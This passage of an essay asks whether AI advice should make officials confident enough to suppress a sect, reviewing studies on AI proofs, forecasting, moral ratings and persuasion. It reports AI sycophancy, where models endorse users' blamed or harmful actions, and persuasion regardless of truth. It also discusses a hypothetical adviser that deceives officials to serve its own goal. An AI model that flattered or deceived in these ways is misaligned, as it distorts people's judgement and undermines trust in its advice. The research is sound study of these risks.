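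In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate bounds a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

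A formal check therefore certifies one exact statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means. Newman's Catholics had the same task with a papal definition. The task is usually easier in mathematics, because the statement of a theorem is often a few lines long even when its proof fills a thousand pages, and rival experts can read and debate the statement.

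Outsiders cannot yet check some claims. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of modern physics, exists in the sense mathematicians require. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, and until then everyone else has only the company's word. OpenAI has been confident and wrong before. In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts thought at least five attempts were probably right, but that one in which OpenAI had been confident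 was wrong.

Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that such errors are hard to catch. Experts aren't looking for them because they are often mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make.

AI proofs can also be hard to understand even when they are correct. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's collection with mathlib, Lean's main library. It finds that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, against 13 per cent in mathlib. Readers normally use intermediate claims to see how an argument works. Mill thought mathematics needed no opponents because students learn the proof together with the theorem. Someone who knows only that a computer accepted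 a proof they cannot follow is certain of the theorem without knowing the grounds for it, which is close to what Mill called dead dogma.

### Forecasts that events can check

Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasters usually do this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

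According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.081 in October 2025, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems have probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. A system built by the company Cassi was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket.

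Results from live tournaments are more mixed. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal Metaculus Cup in which people and AI systems compete directly on about fifty questions. An AI system has won one of these cups. That is an achievement, but luck can matter a lot with so few questions and hundreds of entrants. In the spring 2026 cup, a Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3 per cent, but it was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the very best people slightly ahead of the best systems and forecasts parity in about six months.

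So the officials could ask an AI system some questions about the sect and have good reason to rely on the answers. For example, they might ask how likely it is that more than half the children in the sect's village will have had a measles vaccine by next June. The elders could look up the system's record and, in June, count the vaccinated children.

The officials also want to know whether closing the schools would do more good than leaving them open. That is harder to settle, because nobody will see what would have happened had they chosen otherwise. They could learn something by closing half the sect's schools at random and comparing the villages. But many of the costs described earlier, such as a later government putting a network of informers to other uses, might take thirty years to appear. A good forecasting record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of accuracy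 about those costs. Even with a perfect forecast of both futures, the officials would still have to judge how much a frightened press should count against a healthier village.

### Why a high rating is not a check

Moral questions, such as what a daughter owes her father, have no date on which the answer becomes known. Researchers have instead asked members of the public what they think of AI systems' moral answers, and the public thinks well of those answers.

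In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of explanations of why an act was wrong, one from a person and the other from GPT-4. The participants, who did not at first know that an AI was involved, rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 501 Americans preferred an older model's moral justifications to those of other Americans. In another, 900 people compared GPT-4o's advice on dilemmas sent in by readers with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

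The studies do not establish that GPT-4o gives better moral advice than a distinguished philosopher. To recognise the correct answer to a dilemma, a rater has to know it already or be able to work it out, and the studies had no independent way to check whether the raters could. People who mark an answer as correct may mean that they agree with it, or that it is clear and considerate. If OpenAI had asked 900 members of the public to rate its mathematical manuscripts, some of them might have admired the three it withdrew. The sign error came to light because the mathematics contained a mistake that could be found, whatever readers thought of it.

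A panel of white readers in a slaveholding town in 1850 would probably have rated a graceful defence of slavery above an abolitionist's reply. Their rating would have been good evidence of the town's views, but not of whether slavery was right. Similarly, people's ratings of GPT-4o's advice are good evidence that many will accept it, which matters because of its effect on their certainty.

The ratings can support a more modest claim. If ordinary moral judgement is at least somewhat reliable, advice that strikes most people as right seems somewhat more likely to be right. But this gives the officials little that they lacked, because the support comes from the public's judgement, and they could have consulted the public directly, including the people who read the sect's newspaper.

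### Changing the words of the question

One way to test moral advice without knowing the right answer is to ask the same question in different words. If the adviser gives opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder applied a test of this kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), comparing four leading models of the time with several hundred Americans. Most of the models tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias the human participants did not show. Such a model might say no both when asked whether the schools should close and when asked whether they should stay open. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. The researchers found signs that both biases come from the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

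In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg repeated earlier work on which lives models prefer to save. They found that the models' choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the newer ones may well be more consistent. An official can test this by putting the same question to a system in twenty different ways. If the verdict changes with the wording, he should not rely on it. He learns much less if it stays the same, since a fanatic can also be consistent. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes giving morally acceptable answers from giving them because of the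 considerations that matter morally. A model that has read thousands of discussions of a familiar dilemma can do the first without the second, and may then go wrong on a case that nobody has written about, as might be true of the sect.

### Being told what is right

Philosophers disagree about what officials would gain by accepting the moral judgments of even a reliable AI adviser without seeing its reasons, a practice they call moral deference.

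Most people readily defer to others on matters of fact. A traveller who asks the way to the station knows it once she has been told. It seems stranger to stop eating meat only because a friend with good judgement says it is wrong, while having no idea why. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who does this may well know that eating meat is wrong, but lacks moral understanding. For Hills, moral understanding is a set of abilities, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the details differ. She thinks we have strong reasons to want this understanding, because a good person responds to the reasons that make an act right or wrong.

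In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), the philosopher David Enoch argues that when I am about to do something that may wrong other people, I owe it to them to reduce that risk. If I know somebody whose judgement on such matters is better than mine, he says, I should follow it, whatever the effect on my own understanding. A judge who insisted on working out every prison sentence for himself, when he could ask a wiser colleague, would be putting his own conscience ahead of the prisoners' interests.

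Enoch is persuasive that the officials should defer to a wiser adviser, and Hills is persuasive that they would still lack understanding. If the adviser told them not to close the schools, then by Enoch's argument they should leave them open even if they could not see why. But if it told them to close the schools, they could offer the sect only a verdict without reasons, which fails Nagel's 1987 test. Without understanding, they would also not know what to do next year about another sect that resembled this one only in some ways.

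Both philosophers assume that the officials have found a reliable adviser. Finding one may be the harder part, because nobody can check moral verdicts the way the friends at the restaurant could check their calculator. The American philosopher Sarah McGrath has pointed out that we can only compare a moral expert's verdicts with our own. A verdict we already agree with adds little, and if we disagree, we have to decide who is wrong.

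There is a partial way round this. If someone has often disagreed with a friend and, after thinking it over for a year, come to see that the friend was right, that is some evidence of the friend's good judgement, provided she did the thinking herself. The evidence would be much weaker if the friend had spent the year persuading her. A person who discusses her doubts every evening with the AI system whose judgement is in question is in the same position.

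### Whether greater intelligence would help

The officials may reply that all this concerns the systems of 2026, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would surely be better at ethics too. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that, other things being equal, cleverer people should be better at moral reasoning. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

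Dung nevertheless defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent of each other. A system whose only final goal, *G*, has nothing to do with morality might know which goal would be morally better and be able to change its own goals. But it would need a reason to change them, and all its reasons come from *G*. Judged by *G*, giving up *G* is usually a mistake, just as a footballer who wants his team to win has no reason to take a pill that would make him support the other side.

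One objection is that moral judgements motivate by their nature, so a system that truly judged *G* to be wrong would be moved to give it up. Dung rejects this view, which philosophers still debate. He describes his case as mostly negative. It removes a reason for expecting a superintelligence to be good, but leaves open how hard it would be to build one that is.

His argument applies to an adviser as well as to an agent that acts for itself. A system could know what the officials ought to do about the sect and tell them something else because a different answer served its goal. Watching it solve mathematical problems would teach an official a lot about its ability but nothing about its purposes.

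Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, worries that a system with superhuman technical skills might not be good at philosophy. In 2024 he asked whether AI might be weak at philosophy in the way that image generators had been weak at hands. For a time, they drew convincing faces but hands with six fingers.

The way developers train AI systems gives some support to this worry. A program can check a model's proof of a theorem, so developers can reward the model for millions of correct proofs and no incorrect ones. They can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. For an answer to a philosophical question, they can only ask people or other models to judge it, and a system rewarded in this way may learn to produce philosophy that people like. Almost anyone can spot a sixth finger on a hand in a generated image, but the people marking a bad argument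 about duty may miss its flaws.

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, could answer that superintelligence consists in drawing correct inferences, and that a system that can find a gap in a thousand-page proof will also find the gaps in a moral argument. It probably would find many of them. But philosophers are good at finding such gaps and still disagree, because they often start from different premises. Two valid arguments about daughters may start from opposite views about the worth of obedience, and skill at inference does not show which view to give up. A much better mind might find a way to choose, but people might be unable to recognise it.

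### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that build the leading systems do not claim to have solved this problem. In their published guidelines they mostly tell their models not to act as judges of contested moral questions.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to give balanced information on questions such as abortion, where reasonable and informed people disagree because their values differ. By default, Claude should keep its own opinion on such questions to itself, as many professionals do with the public. It should speak plainly where the evidence is clear, as it is about the shape of the Earth. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise instructs its models by default to describe the significant views fairly and not to steer users towards an agenda.

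Under these rules, the officials should get a direct answer about prayer and fever, and a survey of the arguments about daughters. If they got a flat verdict on daughters instead, they may have pressed for it, worded the question so that only one answer was likely, or used a system whose makers follow other rules. A company can also change its guidelines, so the fact that a model declines to give a verdict is not evidence that the question has no answer.

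Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat a moral conclusion in serious conflict with values that most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems. The rule makes sense for a system that talks to millions of people and cannot yet prove its reliability to any of them. But if an AI system following the rule discovered a real moral error shared by nearly everyone, it would treat its discovery as a likely mistake, and the people most likely to tell it that it was right might be a small sect that publishes its views.

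## What AI advice does to people's certainty: the experiments of 2025 and 2026

Whether or not the AI system's answer about the sect is reliable, the officials may leave the conversation more certain than they were before. If they gain certainty without better grounds, they may cross the confidence threshold for closing the schools while still being as likely to be wrong as before. In 2025 and 2026 several teams ran experiments on how AI advice affects people's confidence, and their results agree less than one might expect.

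### Advice from a chatbot that agrees

AI systems often agree with or flatter their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common it is and how it affects people. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, was published in *Science* in March 2026.

Researchers collected replies from 11 leading models to three sets of messages and counted how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed, and the models sided with the writer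 in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the third set, which were statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as the models affirming users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, treats the gaps as percentage points, which fits the data better. The human figure for the Reddit posts was zero, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated, and 49 is roughly the average of the three gaps, 48, 51 and 47. On this reading, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of the actions in the general requests.

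The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had found the person in their position at fault, and read a reply that either backed or blamed them. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to take their side or disagree. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or put things right.

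Participants who discussed their own quarrel with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point (25 per cent) more in the right than those whose chatbot disagreed. They were also about half a point (10 per cent) less willing to make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined the quarrel, with the difference in how far they thought themselves in the right reaching two points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had agreed. People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

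In one experiment the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Agreement had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, and many people called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. An official who consults an AI system because it belongs to no church or party may therefore be easier to flatter than one who asks a colleague with known loyalties. He can also get agreement without finding other people who share his view, which Mill's modest official had to do.

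Cheng and colleagues' preprint of the same work (October 2025) reported a 50 per cent gap between models and people and described two experiments with 1,604 participants. The *Science* version adds the experiment, with 801 participants, on whether it matters who seems to have written the reply. The results of the two original experiments did not change.

The main weakness is that no group went without advice. Every participant received advice that either backed or faulted them, so the one-point gap could mean that the agreeable chatbot made people surer, that the disagreeing one made them less sure, or both. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but people often took those as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers warn that people elsewhere may react differently.

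Still, given how often models agree with users, an official should give their agreement little weight. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that the sect is wrong, and that the system agrees with 95 per cent of users who are right and 51 per cent of users who are wrong, as it did on the Reddit posts. Its agreement should raise his confidence to only about 88 per cent. If it agreed with just 5 per cent of users who are wrong, the same answer in the same words should raise his confidence to about 99 per cent.

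### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions, which are closer to government policy than quarrels with friends are. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked with chatbots about four political topics, using four different models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people like agreeable AI and fail to notice that it is agreeable, which may create "echo chambers" that make opinions more extreme and people more overconfident. The work was still a preprint when PsyPost described it.

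However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that ordinary models had no effect on people's political attitudes in these experiments. Attitudes changed only when the researchers had told the model to agree or disagree, and even then only sometimes. An official's attitudes might therefore not change if he used an ordinary chatbot, but might change considerably if he had set it up to support his ministry's line.

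Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also varied a model's instructions. They asked 200 Americans to discuss three contested proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, one to agree gently, one to agree strongly, and one had no special instructions. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. No comparison group discussed the proposals without AI, so participants might have become surer just by spending a few minutes on the subject.

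The versions did differ in how often they lowered people's confidence, which fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the version that judged claims on their merits and in about 4 per cent of those with the ordinary model. This difference became statistically uncertain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. Participants rated the version that judged on the merits as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary model. Given the choice, the officials would probably not pick the version that most often lowered their confidence.

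### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Restraint can begin when an official admits that he does not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit this when an AI system can answer for them. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so the model they used was almost always wrong.

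In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In later experiments without money at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9.2 per cent of the time and people without it 27.5 per cent. Some AI users must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Only one experiment measured confidence. With nothing at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

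When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and did better, but they still rarely said that they did not know. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it, as it does at the top of many search results. With no money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent among people who did not see one.

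These participants were not necessarily foolish, because they did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and for most trivia an AI's answer is better than a guess. Newer models the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. So the experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people, and the researchers have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. The experiments do show that when a system is wrong, its users may not suspect it.

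This is a serious problem for questions whose answers nobody can check. Participants in the film experiments could have found out afterwards that the turtle was a different colour, but the officials cannot check an answer about daughters. They therefore cannot tell whether the question is one the system handles well or one like the film questions. Officials who would once have written "undecided" on the file now have an answer to record.

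### Advice that moved people back towards the middle

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that these worries can be exaggerated. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. The tasks included deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise incomes and cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once, talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot that behaved like an ordinary commercial one, or talked with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

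The ordinary chatbot was agreeable and flattering in every task, and about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up closer to those who had started on the other side. Without AI, the two sides' choices differed on average by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers to a task vary. Talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The effect was much the same for moral and other tasks. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

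A flattering adviser can have this effect because it still raises points people had not thought of. Suppose an official leans towards closing the schools, and the chatbot gives him three reasons for closing them and two against. If he had already thought of the reasons for closing, only the two against are new to him. The chatbot instructed to build confidence gave supporting points 77 per cent of the time, and it neither widened the gap nor narrowed it significantly.

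On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot also became more accurate, making errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who decided alone. Their certainty that they had made the best choice rose by 0.14 standard deviations on these tasks, and by 0.12 on tasks where the best choice depended on personal preferences. These effects are small, but unlike Cheng and colleagues' they come from a comparison with people who had no advice.

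Conlon and Schwardmann take the greater certainty as a sign that people found the advice informative. That is reasonable for the tax bill, where accuracy improved too. For questions of preference or value, we cannot tell whether the extra certainty was justified. The chatbot instructed to build confidence raised certainty more than the ordinary one did but appeared to reduce errors less, which suggests that an adviser can make people surer without making them correspondingly more accurate.

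A task that Peter Wason devised in 1960 shows how this happens. People try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from an example such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and sees 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will grow surer with each set, although both sets fit the real rule, "any increasing numbers", just as well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule with feedback from a chatbot. The researchers predicted that feedback confirming people's guesses would raise their confidence more than feedback contradicting them. Conlon and Schwardmann mention evidence from Wason's task that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

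The two largest bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to, because their participants were in different positions. Cheng and colleagues' participants were defending their own conduct in a quarrel and had every reason to want to be right. Conlon and Schwardmann's were new to the problem and had no stake in their first thought. A new minister reading the file on the sect for the first time is more like the second group, and a conversation with a chatbot might well make him more moderate. A minister who has spent ten years denouncing the sect is more like the first group.

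The studies also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that backed them to one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already gave a fair amount of approval. Both results could hold if people dislike contradiction but don't want too much approval. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found them about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time.

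### Moral verdicts and the reasons given for them

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people will let a machine change their minds about right and wrong. It adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room did. The team, at a neuroscience laboratory in Moscow, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In 12 of these, participants heard answers that went against what most people like them thought right.

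Some participants heard those answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Others heard them from what they believed was an AI system, which gave either the answer alone or the answer with a sentence or two of justification. A control group answered without hearing anyone. The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from a set of reference answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average was 1.12 for people who heard the actors, 1.23 for those who heard the AI give reasons, and 1.56 for those who heard only the AI's answers.

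The AI that gave reasons moved people far more than the one that did not, and about as much as a unanimous group of people did. But with around 40 participants in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference between that AI and the unanimous group.

In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of the answers participants gave aloud differed from those they wrote privately. With the AI that gave reasons, the figure was under 3 per cent. Participants seem to have often gone along with the actors without being persuaded, but to have believed the AI. The researchers suggest that influence that changes people's beliefs may last longer, although they did not question anyone again later.

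The "AI" was a set of recordings that a hidden assistant played. None of the actors gave reasons, so the study cannot show whether reasons work better when they come from a machine than from a person. The reasons were often little more than the name of a principle, such as minimising harm. A person may accept a respectable-sounding principle without being able to say why it applies, and so still lack what Hills calls moral understanding, even though a verdict with a justification appears to meet Nagel's test. Some participants said afterwards that they trusted the system because it must have all the moral norms loaded into it. Those who heard only verdicts were more dismissive, and one called it a soulless machine.

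When they think about it, many people are reluctant to let AI decide moral questions. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people mind less if the AI only enforces rules people have already made. They asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Half read that the company had adopted standards and needed someone to apply them, and half read that it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. On a scale from 0 (a human would produce the more ethical result) to 100 (an AI would), the averages were 46.9 for applying the rules and 34.5 for making them. Both are below the midpoint, so participants on average favoured the human even for applying the rules.

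In four earlier experiments by the same team, people thought better of a company when an AI rather than an executive checked that the company was obeying its ethical rules. In one experiment, people who read about the AI rated their willingness to buy the company's shoes at 4.88 out of 7, against 4.53 for those who read about the executive. The researchers traced the preference to a belief that an AI has no selfish motives.

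That belief could matter to the sect even if the officials would never ask a machine what daughters owe their fathers. Many people would dislike the inspectors who enforced a ban on the sect's teaching. An AI system that reads every newspaper might seem fairer because it holds no grudge, but it would still apply a list of forbidden doctrines that the officials wrote, with whatever motives they had.

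### Why a persuasive answer may not be a true one

An AI system that never flattered anyone could still make people too certain by arguing well. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when these experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

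The researchers think the AI systems won mainly because they could produce a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. All the conversations were in writing, so a person speaking face to face might do better against an AI.

Being convinced of a claim is a sign that it is true only if the adviser finds it harder to convince people of false claims than of true ones. This is easy to miss because good evidence is persuasive. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If an adviser can convince you of 60 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, a claim he convinces you of is only about 55 per cent likely to be true. An adviser who can convince you of 40 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones is less persuasive but a better guide, because a claim he convinces you of is 80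 per cent likely to be true.

Too much information makes this worse, because nobody can check twenty claims in a short conversation or notice which facts are missing. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models persuaded people even when the models gave them misinformation. Language models can also persuade people of the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI left people with lasting doubts about conspiracy theories they had believed. Researchers already had good evidence that those theories were false, so they did not have to infer it from the AI's success.

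The officials could test the AI's argument by asking the same system to make the best case for the sect. If that case also convinces them, the persuasiveness of the original argument is very weak evidence that it is right. They should also be careful about drawing conclusions if the sect's elders lose a public debate with the ministry's AI. Mill thought an opinion earned confidence by surviving open contradiction, but a debate between a village printer and a system that can out-argue champion debaters mainly tests which side has the better debating tools.

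### From certainty to intolerance

None of these experiments measured toleration. The researchers asked people whether they would apologise, how sure they were, which choice they would make and whether they would use the chatbot again. None asked people who had just received AI advice whether those who disagreed with them should be allowed to publish, teach or hold meetings. Naveed and Fain came nearest, because one of their three proposals was that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, but people can support moderation in general without wanting to silence their own opponents.

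In the 1950s the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked a large sample of Americans whether they would let an admitted communist give a speech in their town, teach in a college or have a book in the public library. Researchers could easily put similar questions about a disliked group to people who had discussed it with an agreeable chatbot, with a critical one, or with nobody.

Without such a study, the claim that greater certainty reduces toleration depends on older research about moral conviction, a person's sense that an opinion is a matter of right and wrong. In 2005 the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that the stronger people's moral conviction about an issue was, the more distance they wanted from anyone who disagreed. They were less willing to have such a person as a friend or as the owner of a shop they used, and they chose to sit further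 away. Groups whose members disagreed about a moral issue were also less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing on how to settle the dispute.

The psychologists found this even after allowing for other signs of a strong attitude. A rise in certainty may therefore matter less than coming to see the question as a moral one. If an AI makes an official surer that prayer does not cure fevers, the official may feel no more hostile to the sect than before. But the official might be less willing to live with its members if the AI argues persuasively that teaching children to rely on prayer is wicked. The experiments on AI advice measured how sure people were, but not whether a question had become a moral one for them.

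A person can want distance from others without wanting to suppress them. Williams's citizen, who is disgusted by his neighbour but unwilling to use the state against him, would score high on a test of social distance and still be tolerant. Skitka and her colleagues measured something close to his disgust. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 did not test whether AI advice would weaken his refusal to act on that disgust.

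## The assured actor: each argument tested against belief in a superhuman AI

Suppose the officials come to believe that a superhuman AI, one that reasons better than any person on every subject, has shown the sect's teaching to be false and harmful. A person, party or government in this position is an assured actor. The officials no longer have doubts, and they can still close the schools and the press. What they should do depends on why they held back before, because some arguments for toleration relied on doubt and others hardly did.

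### What more confidence does to the sums

Closing the schools gains *G* if the teaching is false and harmful, loses *L* if it is not, and costs *C*, the harm that suppression does in either case. If the officials' confidence is *p*, closing them is worthwhile when *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* − *C* is greater than zero. Rearranging this gives the confidence threshold that *p* has to exceed:

threshold = (*L* + *C*) / (*G* + *L*)

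| Case | *G* | *L* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression does no harm of its own | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| It does some harm | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| It does as much harm as good | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The stakes look enormous | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first case, officials who are 80 per cent sure should expect a result of 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, and should leave the schools open. If the AI makes them 99 per cent sure, the expected result is 0.99 − 0.09, or +0.9, and they should close the schools, even though the sect has done nothing different. An official whose only reason for restraint was that he might be wrong loses that reason once his confidence passes 90 per cent, well short of certainty.

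In the third case, the expected result at 99 per cent is −0.1, and at 100 per cent it is zero. So no amount of confidence makes closing the schools worthwhile, and the same is true whenever *C* is at least as large as *G*.

Mill's and Morley's reasons for tolerating error belong in *C*. Mill said that people who never meet an opponent forget why their own belief is true, and that fear of heresy stops timid people from thinking. Morley said that a ban warps the rest of society and lets governments neglect slower remedies. These harms can occur even when the sect is entirely wrong, so proving it wrong does not reduce them.

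A superhuman AI could make some of them smaller in other ways. A ministry with a machine that reads every newspaper needs fewer informers. The machine could also argue the sect's case to schoolchildren, the kind of substitute for real opponents that Mill wanted. And it might foresee the side effects that Morley thought nobody could foresee, although the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), doubts that it always could. If several such systems exist, one may be able to predict another only by running through all of its reasoning, which would leave no time to predict anything.

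These improvements do not help the nurse who has noticed patients dying alone. She is afraid to write her article because the sect says the same thing, and she will be more afraid if she knows that a machine reads everything. An AI that can argue so well also reduces *G*, because the officials gain less by closing the sect's newspaper if the AI can answer every issue by the next morning in words a villager can follow.

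The last case in the table is Lewis's Inquisitor, who thinks souls are at stake. With *G* at 1,000, he needs to be only 1 per cent sure. An adviser could therefore lead the officials to suppress the sect by persuading them that the stakes are much higher than they had thought, without making them any surer that the sect's teaching is false.

So the argument from the mere chance of error fails against an assured actor. The argument from the harms of suppression still applies, but it depends on how *C* compares with *G*, and either can be greater.

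### Whether the officials have earned their confidence

The sums are a sensible guide only if *p* is the confidence the officials are entitled to, rather than the confidence they feel. Suppose they are entitled to 80 per cent before they consult the AI. If an independent adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time agrees with them, they may raise this to about 99 per cent. If the AI, like the flattering chatbots described earlier, simply repeats its users' opinions half the time, and is otherwise as accurate as the adviser, its agreement raises the figure to only about 88 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent threshold in the first case.

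The officials may think 95 per cent too low a figure for a superhuman system. Suppose that the system never makes a mistake if it is superhuman, and otherwise agrees with whoever is using it. If they give these two possibilities even odds, its agreement raises their confidence from 80 to about 89 per cent. If they are 90 per cent sure that it is superhuman, their confidence rises to about 98 per cent. Once the system is very accurate, further accuracy adds little to their confidence, which is limited by the chance that they have misjudged the system.

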